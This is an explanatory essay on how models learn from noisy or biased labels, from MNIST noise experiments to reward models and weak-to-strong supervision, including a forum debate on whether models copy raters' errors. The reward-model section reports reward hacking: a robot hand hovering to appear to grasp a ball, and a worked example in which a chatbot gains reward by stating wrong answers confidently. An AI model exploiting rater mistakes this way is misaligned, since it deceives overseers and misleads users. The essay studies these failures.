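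The experimenters attribute this tolerance to averaging during training. After each batch of examples, the network is updated using the average of the changes computed from the individual examples. The changes from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slight surplus of correct labels add up. If so, training with larger batches should tolerate noise better, and it did. When the experimenters simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the average loss that the noise would produce, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

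Noisier labels require more training data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels too, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. Theory gives a similar factor of about 21. With *a* random labels per clean one, the signal strength is 1/(1 + *a*), so the bound of Zhu and colleagues suggests that the total should grow with (1 + *a*)². The agreement may be partly luck, since the bound describes worst cases.

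Rolnick and colleagues also found that training on clean labels always worked better than training on the same number of noisy ones. Models tolerated noise even when it favoured particular wrong classes, as long as the right label stayed the most common.

### Random digits and disagreeing doctors

Guan and colleagues used the more common design, in which each MNIST image has a single label and the experimenter corrupts it once, before training. Their network had a test error of 1.01% when trained on correct labels. The error rose to 2.29% when each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, and to 8.23% when the chance was 80%. The network failed abruptly only when the labels became even less reliable.

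They also estimated the value of a noisy label by dividing the information it carries about the true digit by the information in a perfect label. For labels that are wrong 80% of the time, the ratio is about 0.019, so 60,000 of them should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, the network needed about 1,000 clean labels to reach a similar error.

Real labellers are harder to outperform because their mistakes are not random. The main experiment in *Who Said What* concerned diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Two doctors grading the same image agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading an image again gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. The training set held about 126,500 images, most of them graded by only a few doctors. For the 3,547 test images, three retina specialists discussed every disagreement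 until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues excluded from the training data all grades by anyone who had graded test images, so the network could not score well by learning those specialists' habits.

A network trained on the average of the doctors' opinions had an error of 23.83% on the consensus grades. A second network predicted the opinion of each of 31 graders separately (30 individual doctors, with the rest combined into one) and then averaged the predictions, which lowered the error to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give each prediction lowered it further, to 20.58%.

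Whenever two doctors disagree, at least one is wrong. A disagreement rate of 44.6% therefore implies an average error of at least 22.3% per doctor, slightly more than the best network's error. The comparison is rough, because the test images came from a different mix of clinics, but it suggests that the network did somewhat better than a typical labeller. The averaging across 31 doctors can explain this, because even systematic errors partly cancel when some doctors grade too severely and others too leniently. An error that nearly all the doctors share would not cancel, and the network would learn it.

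### Memorization

The derivations describe the best predictor of the labels, but a large network can instead memorize its training labels, even arbitrary ones (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021, cited in Priebe and colleagues). Memorizing wrong labels makes the network less accurate on new examples.

A network that memorizes wrong labels usually does so late in training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images. As training went on, its predictions for those images switched to the wrong labels.

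The order follows from how much each example contributes to a training step. With the usual loss, the contribution is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gives the example's label. With two classes and 20% of labels wrong, a model might start by giving each class a probability of 0.5. Each example then contributes equally, so the correct labels have more total effect because there are four times as many. Once the model gives the true class 0.8, the gap is 0.2 for each correctly labelled example and 0.8 for each wrongly labelled one, so the two groups balance. A model that cannot distinguish the groups would stop there, with its probabilities matching the label frequencies. A large network can lower its loss further by using details specific to individual examples, and from then on the wrong labels contribute most of the change.

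Liu and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, provided the points have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early learning therefore does not depend on anything special to deep networks. The late phase does not erase everything the network has learned. In the results they report for CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, ordinary training still ended at 81.9% clean accuracy, well above the accuracy of the labels. A method that limits memorization by keeping the network close to a running average of its own earlier outputs reached 89.2%.

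*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) compared many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. Networks that fitted more of the correct labels did better on clean test images, and those that fitted more of the wrong labels did worse. The researchers also took two networks of the same design, one trained on clean labels and the other on noisy labels, and trained each further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on clean labels took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label, while the other took two.

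A network can first disagree with wrong labels and later reproduce almost all of them. In a preliminary preprint, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image networks pretrained on photographs. One set of CIFAR-10 labels came from people and was wrong for 39.4% of the images checked. A network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after forty. After two passes, the network's loss on each label also separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.98, which indicates that the early disagreements were mostly with wrong labels.

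This lowered the final networks' accuracy on new images. Clean accuracy ended at 72.1% with those human labels. With symmetric noise that made 58% of the labels wrong, it ended at 48.1%, only a few points above the accuracy of the labels themselves. Li and colleagues then removed the examples that an automatic check of the trained network had flagged as mislabelled, and trained again from the same starting point. Accuracy rose to 89.1% and 94.7%, respectively. Removing equally many examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points in every setting they tried, so the wrong labels had been limiting the networks' accuracy.

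Language models behave much the same way, at least at modest sizes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both from before 2022, and the newer Qwen3-1.7B. One task was to sort news articles by topic, and 38% of its human labels were wrong. The others involved judging sentences or pairs of sentences, with 40% symmetric noise. By the end of training, the models had fitted most of the wrong labels, and their loss separated wrong labels from right ones little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.56. However, three of five RoBERTa runs on a task about duplicate questions never fitted the wrong labels. The two older models made twenty passes through the data and Qwen3 made six, so the result is weak evidence about a much larger model that sees each label once or twice.

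A model with less capacity to memorize wrong labels can stay accurate even after long training. Zhu and colleagues left a large pretrained image network unchanged and fitted only a linear classifier to its outputs. Trained on human CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of which were wrong, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy on clean labels without any correction for noise, although the pretrained network may have supplied much of the concept.

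The same network trained on the same noisy labels can therefore pass or fail the test depending on when training stops. Toner and Storkey found that held-out noisy labels can help choose when to stop, while Burns and colleagues call using clean labels for this cheating. If the label errors are random, a network that has memorized them after long training cannot predict which new examples the labeller will get wrong. Its low accuracy on clean labels then comes from the memorized errors affecting its predictions on new examples, and it has learned neither the concept nor the labelling process well.

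### Why a pass under random noise fits both explanations

In the most extreme MNIST experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, an image of a seven had the label "seven" 10.9% of the time and the label for each other digit 9.9% of the time. A network that had learned only the labelling process, and gave the most likely label, would answer "seven". A network that had learned to read digits would give the same answer, so the 91% accuracy in this experiment does not favour either explanation.

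The eye-disease results also support this point. Guan and colleagues got the highest accuracy from the networks they had explicitly trained to predict each doctor's label.

Zhu and colleagues call a task *immune* to label noise if the most likely label is the most likely true class for every example. They prove that only symmetric noise below its limit guarantees immunity for every task. But in an immune task, the best predictor of the labels and the best predictor of the truth choose the same class for every example, so we can't tell which one a model has learned by testing it on cleaner labels, however many we use.

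## What happens when the labelling errors follow a pattern?

When labelling errors follow a pattern, a model can learn that pattern, whereas random errors have nothing in common and can be averaged away. For example, if the reviewers mark most tidy-looking wrong answers "correct", the model can learn to associate tidiness with correctness. Ten times as many labels would help the model ignore random marking mistakes, but they would also make this association clearer.

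### The same noise rate can do very different damage

Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the label on example *x* is wrong. The noise rate *r* is the average of *e*(*x*) over all examples. On a yes-or-no task where every example has a definite right answer, a model that always gives the most likely label is wrong exactly where *e*(*x*) is above one half. We can't tell how many such examples there are from the noise rate alone. In every row of this table, the labeller gets about 100 of 1,000 items wrong.

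| Where the labeller's errors fall | Chance of an error on those items | Clean accuracy of the best label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 10% | 100% |
| 250 of the items | 40% | 100% |
| 100 of the items | 100% | 90% |
| 160 of the items | 62.5% | 84% |

In the last row, the model is less accurate than its training labels. The labeller gets about 60 of the 160 troublesome items right, but the wrong label is more likely for each one, so the model gets all 160 wrong.

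This effect is limited because the best label predictor gets an item wrong only if that item's label is wrong more than half the time. At a noise rate of *r*, such items can make up at most 2*r* of the total, so the predictor's clean accuracy cannot fall below 1 − 2*r*. This holds for any number of classes, because a wrong label can be the most common one only if the right label appears less than half the time. With 10% noise, the predictor therefore scores between 80% and 100% on clean labels, depending on how the errors are spread.

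Stopping training early limits the memorization of random errors, but it may not help much when the errors follow a pattern. A pattern such as "pass anything tidy" is a single rule that fits many examples, so a network could learn it as early as the concept.

### Twenty noisy labels for every clean one

Rolnick and colleagues trained networks that learned to recognise digits from a hundred random labels for each clean one. They also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, training a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. If the noise is uniform, an image of a seven is labelled "seven" about 14.3% of the time and each of the other nine digits about 9.5% of the time.

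The experimenters then made the noise less uniform by raising *δ* from 0 to 1. At 0 the noise is uniform, and at 1 the most common false label for each digit is as likely as the correct one. The probabilities of the other false labels change linearly between these extremes. At *δ* = 0.5, if the correct label keeps its 14.3% share, the most common false label has about 11.9%.

They also varied which false labels were common. In one version, these were digits that a network easily confuses with the right one, which they identified by training repeatedly on a small part of MNIST and recording the mistakes. In another, they were the digits least often confused with it, and in a third they were chosen at random. The choice made little difference, although choosing at random seemed to hurt performance slightly more than using easily confused digits.

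Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until *δ* was almost 1, then fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, according to one reader of the plotted results. Accuracy should be roughly 50% when the correct label and a wrong one are equally likely for each digit. By chance, one of the two will still appear slightly more often in the training set, and it will be the correct one for about half of the digits.

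This noise is class-dependent, meaning that every seven has the same chance of being labelled a one, however it is drawn. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the tidy wrong answers, which are a recognizable group within a class. It also stops at the point where the false label is as common as the true one, so it never tests a false label that is more common.

### The dispute over what this shows

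In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia uses this result to argue against Doomimir, the pessimist. She asks why biased human ratings should cause anything worse than "a small performance reduction" if a network can learn digits from twenty noisy labels per correct one. She admits that the experiment may not apply to future AI systems, but says the same of the thought experiments on the other side. The dialogue ends before Doomimir can present his own evidence.

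Readers on LessWrong, the forum where the dialogue appeared, continued the argument in 2024. A critic of Yudkowsky's claim that models learn raters' predictable errors cited the paper's finding that networks tolerate several patterns of noise. A defender answered that the experiment was consistent with the claim, because the correct label was always the most probable one until the tie. The claim concerns cases where labellers choose the wrong label most often, and the defender expected the network to choose it too in those cases.

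The critic argued that a network outputting the most common label does not by itself confirm Yudkowsky's story. In one sense, the critic said, every network must output that label, because its outputs mean only what people name them. The critic also thought that a rule such as "mislabel ones as sevens, often but less than half the time" was regular and easy to describe. If networks learn errors of that kind, accuracy should have dropped noticeably as the errors became more frequent, but it did not.

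The defender replied by separating what a network learns from how the experimenter reads its answer. Suppose a labeller calls 20% of ones "seven". A network that learns this perfectly will give "seven" a probability of about 20% when it sees a one. If the experimenter counts only the network's top answer, as is usual, that answer is still "one", which is correct. As the error rate rises, accuracy should stay almost flat until the two labels are equally common, drop to about half at that point, and approach zero once the false label is clearly more common. If the experimenter instead drew an answer at random according to the network's probabilities, accuracy would decline steadily from the start.

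The critic called this prediction reasonable but wrong, because accuracy in the paper falls well before the tie. The critic seems to mean the graph for ImageNet under uniform noise, since they mentioned accuracy measured on the network's top five answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with five random labels per clean one, the correct label appears about 16.8% of the time and each wrong one about 0.08%. The correct label is therefore about 200 times as common as any wrong one, and a network that had learned the label frequencies would lose no accuracy.

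A third commenter suggested that the noise might make training harder because the network had too little data to learn to ignore it. The MNIST results support this, because the noise did no harm when Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch. The decline in their ordinary MNIST runs must therefore have come from training on a limited sample of random labels. The limited sample could have made each training step less reliable or given the network wrong labels to memorize, and the simulation can't separate these effects because it removes both. The simulation also used a two-layer network on digits, so it is plausible but unproven that the result extends to ImageNet.

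The defender therefore has the better explanation of the accuracy curves, if it is read as describing what a network learns from plenty of data. But the critic is right that a classifier's top answers can stay correct despite quite large biases, when those biases affect only a minority of judgements. This matters in practice because many human biases are of this kind.

Neither point shows whether the network learned the concept or the labelling process, because the concept and the process give the same top answer before the tie. Making "one" the most common label for sevens would not help either. A network that starts with no knowledge of digits can learn which shape is called "seven" only from the labels. It could sort the images perfectly into ten groups but give one group the wrong name and score zero on it. The low score would then come from the wrong name, and would be little evidence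 of whether the network had modelled a labeller.

A more useful experiment would confine the errors to part of a class. Most sevens could be labelled correctly, but those with a crossbar labelled "one" 80% of the time. The ordinary sevens would teach the network what "seven" means. If it then called the crossed sevens "seven", it would be following the concept over the labels, and if it called them "one", it would have learned the exception. The defender conceded that the original experiment was not highly relevant either way, which seems fair as far as this argument is concerned.

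### Collecting mistakes that people really make

When researchers add label errors artificially, they also choose the pattern, so naturally occurring errors make a better test. Google's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a way to control how many of these errors a dataset contains. The researchers searched the web for images using class names such as "ladybug" and used each search term as the label for its results. Three to five annotators then checked the label of each of the nearly 213,000 images. The researchers replaced clean training images with wrongly labelled ones from this collection to build ten datasets in which up to 80% of the labels were wrong.

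Web errors differ from a labeller's errors because an image that wrongly turns up in a search for "ladybug" may belong to none of the classes. Even if most images labelled "ladybug" show something else, images of real ladybugs may still be labelled "ladybug" more often than anything else. The network could then learn many wrong labels for the other images and still classify ladybugs correctly, so a label error rate of 80% does not imply that the wrong label is the best guess for any image in the test set.

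Rolnick and colleagues found some support for this with artificial noise. They added pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, to CIFAR-10 and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. A six-layer network lost only about half as much accuracy as it did when the mislabelled pictures came from CIFAR-10. Pictures of static with random labels did not visibly reduce accuracy. However, these labels were random, whereas pictures that a search engine returns by mistake usually have some connection with the search term.

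Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, took their errors from disagreements between annotators. One of their datasets, TweetNLP, consists of 26,435 words and symbols from 1,827 tweets, and the task is to give each its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Seventeen experts had tagged the tweets. Crowd workers had later tagged them again, and their tags were combined by majority vote. Treating the experts' tags as correct, Chong and colleagues made three kinds of human error:

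- **Dissenting label:** they replaced randomly chosen expert tags with tags from annotators who had disagreed, as if quality control had missed some bad answers.
- **Dissenting worker:** they picked an annotator at random and used all of that person's disagreements, then repeated this with other annotators until they had enough errors. This preserves the habits of individual workers.
- **Crowd majority:** they used the tag that most of the crowd workers had chosen wherever it differed from the experts' tag.

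Majority voting removes many individual mistakes, but it makes an error more frequent when most workers share it. If each worker has a 60% chance of choosing a particular wrong label, the majority of five independent workers chooses it about 68% of the time, and the majority of a larger group chooses it more often. The errors that remain after a vote are therefore mostly shared ones, which a model can learn.

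Chong and colleagues applied these methods, along with uniform and class-dependent noise, at eight levels from 0% to 20%. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version of the data and tested it on both the experts' tags and tags with the same kind of noise as the training data. Accuracy on the experts' tags stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise but fell linearly as human errors increased. Accuracy on the tags with human errors appeared to rise over the same range, so an evaluator with only those tags would have concluded that worse training data was producing a better model.

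The training losses suggest why. Uniform and class-dependent errors had high losses because the model gave the wrong tags a low probability. The losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct tags. In a collection of film reviews, the losses on errors confirmed by crowd workers also overlapped with those on clean reviews. Chong and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "quickly drift" towards systematic errors, so pretraining gave only limited protection against them.

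### Two models with the same score

Chong and colleagues trained 40 models on each of two versions of TweetNLP and selected one using noisy validation labels. One version had 5% errors, which came from dissenting workers and dissenting labels. The other kept every disagreement between the crowd majority and the experts, which made 20.46% of its tags wrong.

| Training and test errors | Agreement with the noisy test tags | Accuracy on the experts' tags |
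|---|---|---|
| Individual dissent, 5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Crowd majority, 20.46% | 89.3% | 82.0% |

Both models scored the same on the noisy test, although one was almost 11 points more accurate than the other. The test underestimated the better model's accuracy by 3.5 points, as we would expect from independent errors, and overestimated the worse model's by 7.3 points.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many label errors each model copied. Let *b* again be agreement on label errors, and let *a* be the share of mislabelled words to which the model gives the experts' tag. With more than two classes, the exact relation between the two scores becomes

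clean accuracy − noisy agreement = *r*(*a* − *b*)

If the test words have the same error rate as the dataset, *b* must be about 36 points higher than *a* for the crowd-majority model. The model can match at most 100% of the correct tags, so it must reproduce at least 48% of the crowd's errors to reach 89.3% agreement. It reproduces at most 68%, because *a* and *b* cannot add up to more than 100%. By the same calculation, the model trained on individual dissent agrees with at most 15% of the label errors.

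Some of the crowd's errors may be on words that would confuse any model. The model trained on individual dissent offers a rough check on this, though it is not a proper clean-trained control. It disagreed with the experts on 7.2% of words. Even if every one of those disagreements repeated a crowd error, they would account for only about 35% of the crowd's errors. If both models were tested on the same words, at least 13 percentage points of the crowd-majority model's agreement with the crowd's errors must come from something other than confusing words, most likely its training labels.

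That model was still slightly more accurate than its labels, at 82.0% against 79.5%. It had evidently avoided some of the crowd's mistakes but learned many others. Using the other model as a stand-in for the control gives a performance gap recovered of about 0.19. A researcher who checked only whether the model beat its labels would have counted this result as a success.

Choosing a different model would not have helped much. The one selected with noisy validation labels ranked tenth of the 40 by true accuracy, but selecting with the experts' labels raised accuracy only from 82.0% to 82.1%. Chong and colleagues also tried to repair the test set by correcting the labels to which their models gave the lowest probability. With 5% individual dissent, this brought measured accuracy to 92.9%, close to the true 93.0%. With crowd-majority errors, measured accuracy was still 88.5%, compared with a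 true accuracy of 82.0%. A method that looks for low-probability labels tends to miss errors that the model has learned.

These disagreements may not all be mistakes. Part-of-speech tagging depends on conventions, such as how to tag a hashtag that serves as a noun, and crowd workers may have followed different conventions from the experts. A model trained only on the crowd's tags gets no information about what the experts decided, like the network with the wrong name for sevens. The experiment shows that the model adopted much of the crowd's practice, but it cannot show that the model had learned the experts' answer and gave the crowd's anyway. Testing the model against tags from new annotators could show how much of that practice was peculiar to the original crowd.

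### Small biases matter more in reward models

The developers of chatbots also learn from fallible labels, in this case from people's choices between replies. They train a *reward model* to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms and *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the further apart the scores are, the more predictable the choice.

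Random labelling errors bring the scores closer together without changing their order. If people prefer one reply 90% of the time but hit the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, the recorded preference is 82%, and the difference between the two replies' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5.

A bias towards particular replies changes the chatbot's rewards, even if it leaves the ranking in most comparisons unchanged. Suppose raters prefer a hesitant right answer to a hesitant wrong one 90% of the time, but to a confident wrong one only 70% of the time. A reward model that learns these rates still ranks the right answer first in both pairs, so a test that checks only the rankings would find no error. But if the right answer scores 0, the hesitant wrong answer scores −2.2 and the confident wrong one −0.85. A chatbot that doesn't know the right answer will therefore score 1.35 points higher if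 it states a wrong one confidently rather than hesitantly.

This weakens the reassurance Simplicia drew from the MNIST experiment. Counting only the top answer hides a bias that affects a minority of labels, but a chatbot trained on the scores can exploit it. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' habits exactly and that nothing else restrains the chatbot. It doesn't show how serious the result would be in practice, so it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion that the outcome is fatal.

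In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described a well-known example of a system exploiting a rater's mistake. They trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, using human choices between recordings of its behaviour, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the ball. This was an observed result, and the rater's error followed a simple pattern. In the LessWrong discussion, Simplicia's side objected that the robot had learned entirely by trial and error, without a language model's pretraining on text. The two sides then returned to whether such pretraining favours learning the concept or the raters' weaknesses.

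The discussion produced little evidence on whether larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Doomimir's side mentioned hearing from people in the field that they do, but gave no measurements. Simplicia's side cited Gao and colleagues (2022), who found that the size of the model being trained made little difference to how badly it over-optimized a reward model. Their result came from a simulation in which another reward model replaced the human raters, so it does not show how models of different sizes respond to human mistakes.

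Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used human judges to evaluate summaries written by language models. They trained the models to score highly on a reward model, and varied the strength of a penalty that kept each language model close to its starting point. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's actual preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

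The raters disliked those summaries, so the reward model had failed to predict the labelling process on unusual text. This is not evidence that it had learned the raters' bad habits. The experimenters tested the model with the same kind of human judgement used in training, so they could detect this failure but not a bias that the raters and the reward model shared. To detect a shared bias, they would have needed a second set of judgements from people less prone to it, such as readers with enough time to check each summary against the original text.

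## Do language models copy the mistakes of a weaker supervisor?

When one model labels data for another, the student can in principle learn all of the label errors. A human reviewer may mislabel one copy of a proof by accident and label the next correctly, but a trained model normally gives the same output each time it sees the same example, so features of the example determine each of its errors. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that, with unlimited training data, a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero.

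A student that beats its supervisor has therefore not fully learned the labelling process, so passing the test is more informative here than under random noise, where a model that copied the labelling process perfectly would also pass. But the student may still have copied many of the supervisor's mistakes.

### Language tasks, chess and chat preferences

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested supervisors and students of many sizes in three settings, with a control for each student size.

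The first setting was 22 language tasks, including science questions, tweet sentiment and ethical judgements. Burns and colleagues turned every task into yes-or-no items, with equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing would score 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes".

In the second setting, a model read the moves of a chess game and had to write the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 with its highest-probability move. The third setting was reward modelling, with human preference data that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

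| Setting | PGR with ordinary training | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the student is only slightly larger | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

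Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of student and supervisor sizes. But on chess, some large students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles when they replaced the one large step between supervisor and student with several small ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This *bootstrapping* helped because chess students recovered more of the performance gap when they were close to their supervisor in size. It made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, where small steps had no such advantage.

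### Signs of copying

In reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate at first, then less accurate well before they had finished one pass through the training data. They had seen each example at most once, so they had little chance to memorize individual labels. The decline therefore suggests that they were learning a pattern in their supervisors' errors and applying it to new examples.

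In all three settings, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. The chess result suggests copying most strongly, because a position usually has dozens of legal moves and two players who err at random will rarely choose the same bad one. But both models might still choose the same bad move because it resembles a good one, without any copying.

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. In the forum dispute over Yudkowsky's claim that models learn raters' errors, his critic cited this trend as evidence that larger models do not copy more errors.

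But larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so a student's agreement with the supervisor's label errors can fall even as copying increases. Suppose that on the label errors, a small control gives the supervisor's wrong answer 60% of the time and a small student 80%. For a large control and a large student, the figures are 30% and 60%. The student's agreement has fallen by 20 points, but the gap between student and control has grown from 20 points to 30. The published trend covers only students, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

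In another experiment, Burns and colleagues found that a student may represent the concept better than its answers suggest. On some of the language tasks, they trained a student on the supervisor's labels, then used true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to its internal activations. The classifier was 78% accurate, noticeably better than the student's own answers. The same kind of classifier was 72% accurate when fitted to the model before this training, and a model fully trained on true labels was 82% accurate. Training on the supervisor's labels had apparently made the true labels easier to recover from the student's activations, although its answers still repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

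### How the confidence loss works

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + *α* × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The student's own verdict is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* sets how much weight the verdict gets. The formula is equivalent to training on one blended target:

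target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's probability + *α* × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a tidy but wrong answer a 70% chance of being correct, while the student gives it 20%. Ordinary training pushes the student up towards 70%. If *α* is 0.75 and the student's probability rounds down to 0, the target is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the answer is wrong. But if the student had started at 60%, its probability would have rounded up to 1 and the target would have been 92.5%, making it more confident in the supervisor's mistake.

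If the cut-off for rounding is one half, a supervisor that disagrees with the student cannot move the target past it once *α* reaches one half, even if the supervisor is completely certain. A student trained with *α* that high from the start would reinforce whatever answers it gave before it had learned the task. Burns and colleagues therefore raised *α* gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also chose the cut-off so that half of each batch rounded to 1, which matches the balance of the tasks and should stop a student from drifting towards giving the same answer to everything.

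With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it made no difference or made results worse. This makes sense because the added term contains no new information about the correct answers. It strengthens the student's existing predictions, which helps only when those are more reliable than the supervisor's labels.

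The confidence loss also made the student agree less often with the supervisor, mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the supervisor, so it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

Other ways of making a student more decisive may work too. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that students consistently improved with the addition of *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the student's and supervisor's places in the loss. If the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance, ordinary cross-entropy is smallest when the student also says 70%, while the reverse version is smallest when the student says 100%. The reverse version pushes hard only when the supervisor is confident, because its push is proportional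 to the logarithm of the supervisor's odds. A 95% label therefore counts about fifteen times as much as a 55% one.

Unlike the confidence loss, reverse cross-entropy always pushes the model towards the supervisor's preferred answer. It can therefore reduce the influence of errors the supervisor was unsure about, but not of confident errors.

### Are 28 of 34 errors copied?

In the forum dispute, a defender of Yudkowsky's claim used the agreement figures to estimate how much harm copying did, reading approximate values for the language tasks from the published graphs. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of its correct answers, and a mid-sized student agreed with about 70% of its wrong ones.

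Out of 100 items, the student therefore got 34 wrong, 6 where the supervisor was right and 28 where the supervisor was also wrong. The defender called the 6 errors "just being dumb" and attributed the other 28 to learning the supervisor's mistakes. If so, copying caused most of the student's errors.

Another participant objected that this assumes the student would have been right on all 40 items the supervisor got wrong if it hadn't copied. Some of those items may be hard for both models. In an extreme case, the student and supervisor are the same size, and a control trained on true labels is about as accurate as the supervisor and makes many of the same mistakes. High agreement on errors is then almost no evidence of copying.

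The relevant comparison is with the same model trained on true labels. The defender's figures include no such control, so the control in this table is invented. It gets wrong 3 of the 60 items the supervisor labelled correctly and 16 of the 40 the supervisor mislabelled.

| | Errors where the supervisor was right (60 items) | Errors where the supervisor was wrong (40 items) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
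| Student | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Invented control | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Difference | 3 | 12 | 15 |

With this control, the supervisor's labels led the student to make 15 extra errors, 12 of them on items the supervisor got wrong. Those 12 are about a third of the student's 34 errors, far fewer than the defender's 28, and they may not all be copies. The student also made 3 extra errors on items the supervisor got right. These cannot be copies, and they suggest that poor labels made the student slightly worse in general. If its error rate rose by the same 5 percentage points on the 40 items the supervisor got wrong, that would explain 2 of the 12.

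The defender's broader conclusion could still be right, since 12 of the 15 errors the student makes beyond the control's total fall on the supervisor's mistakes. In this example, copying explains a minority of the student's errors but most of the gap between the student and the control. That depends on the choice of control, because if the control had also missed 28 of the 40 items, there would be no extra errors to attribute to copying.

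A control's overall accuracy can sometimes give a minimum for the student's excess errors without item-by-item results. If this control makes 19 errors overall, it can get at most 19 of the 40 items the supervisor got wrong. The student gets 28 of those items wrong, which is at least 9 more than the control. Burns and colleagues published the accuracy of their controls but plotted agreement only for students.

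### Errors that models share without copying

Two language models often make the same mistakes even when neither was trained on the other's labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

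Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, and one pair of closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that never supervised each other can therefore share many wrong answers, so a shared wrong answer alone does not show that one model copied another.

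A later experiment included the control that was missing from the forum dispute. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and three students with 7 to 9 billion. For all twelve pairs, they trained the student on the supervisor's labels, using the confidence loss and 15 of the language tasks from the original experiment. They also trained each student on the true labels.

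On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the students 82.5% and the controls 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also estimate a ceiling of 89.2%, reached by combining what the supervisor and the control each got right. If that is the share of items that at least one of them answered correctly, the other shares follow by subtraction:

- Both were wrong on 10.8% of items.
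- Only the supervisor was wrong on 10.0%.
- Only the control was wrong on 2.9%.

The supervisor was wrong on 20.8% of items, and the control also got about half of those items wrong without having seen any of the supervisor's labels.

On items that only the supervisor got wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1%. These repeated mistakes made up roughly 2.8 of the students' 17.5 errors per 100 items. The forum method would also have counted every student error on items that both the supervisor and the control missed as copying, which could have raised the total to as many as 13.6.

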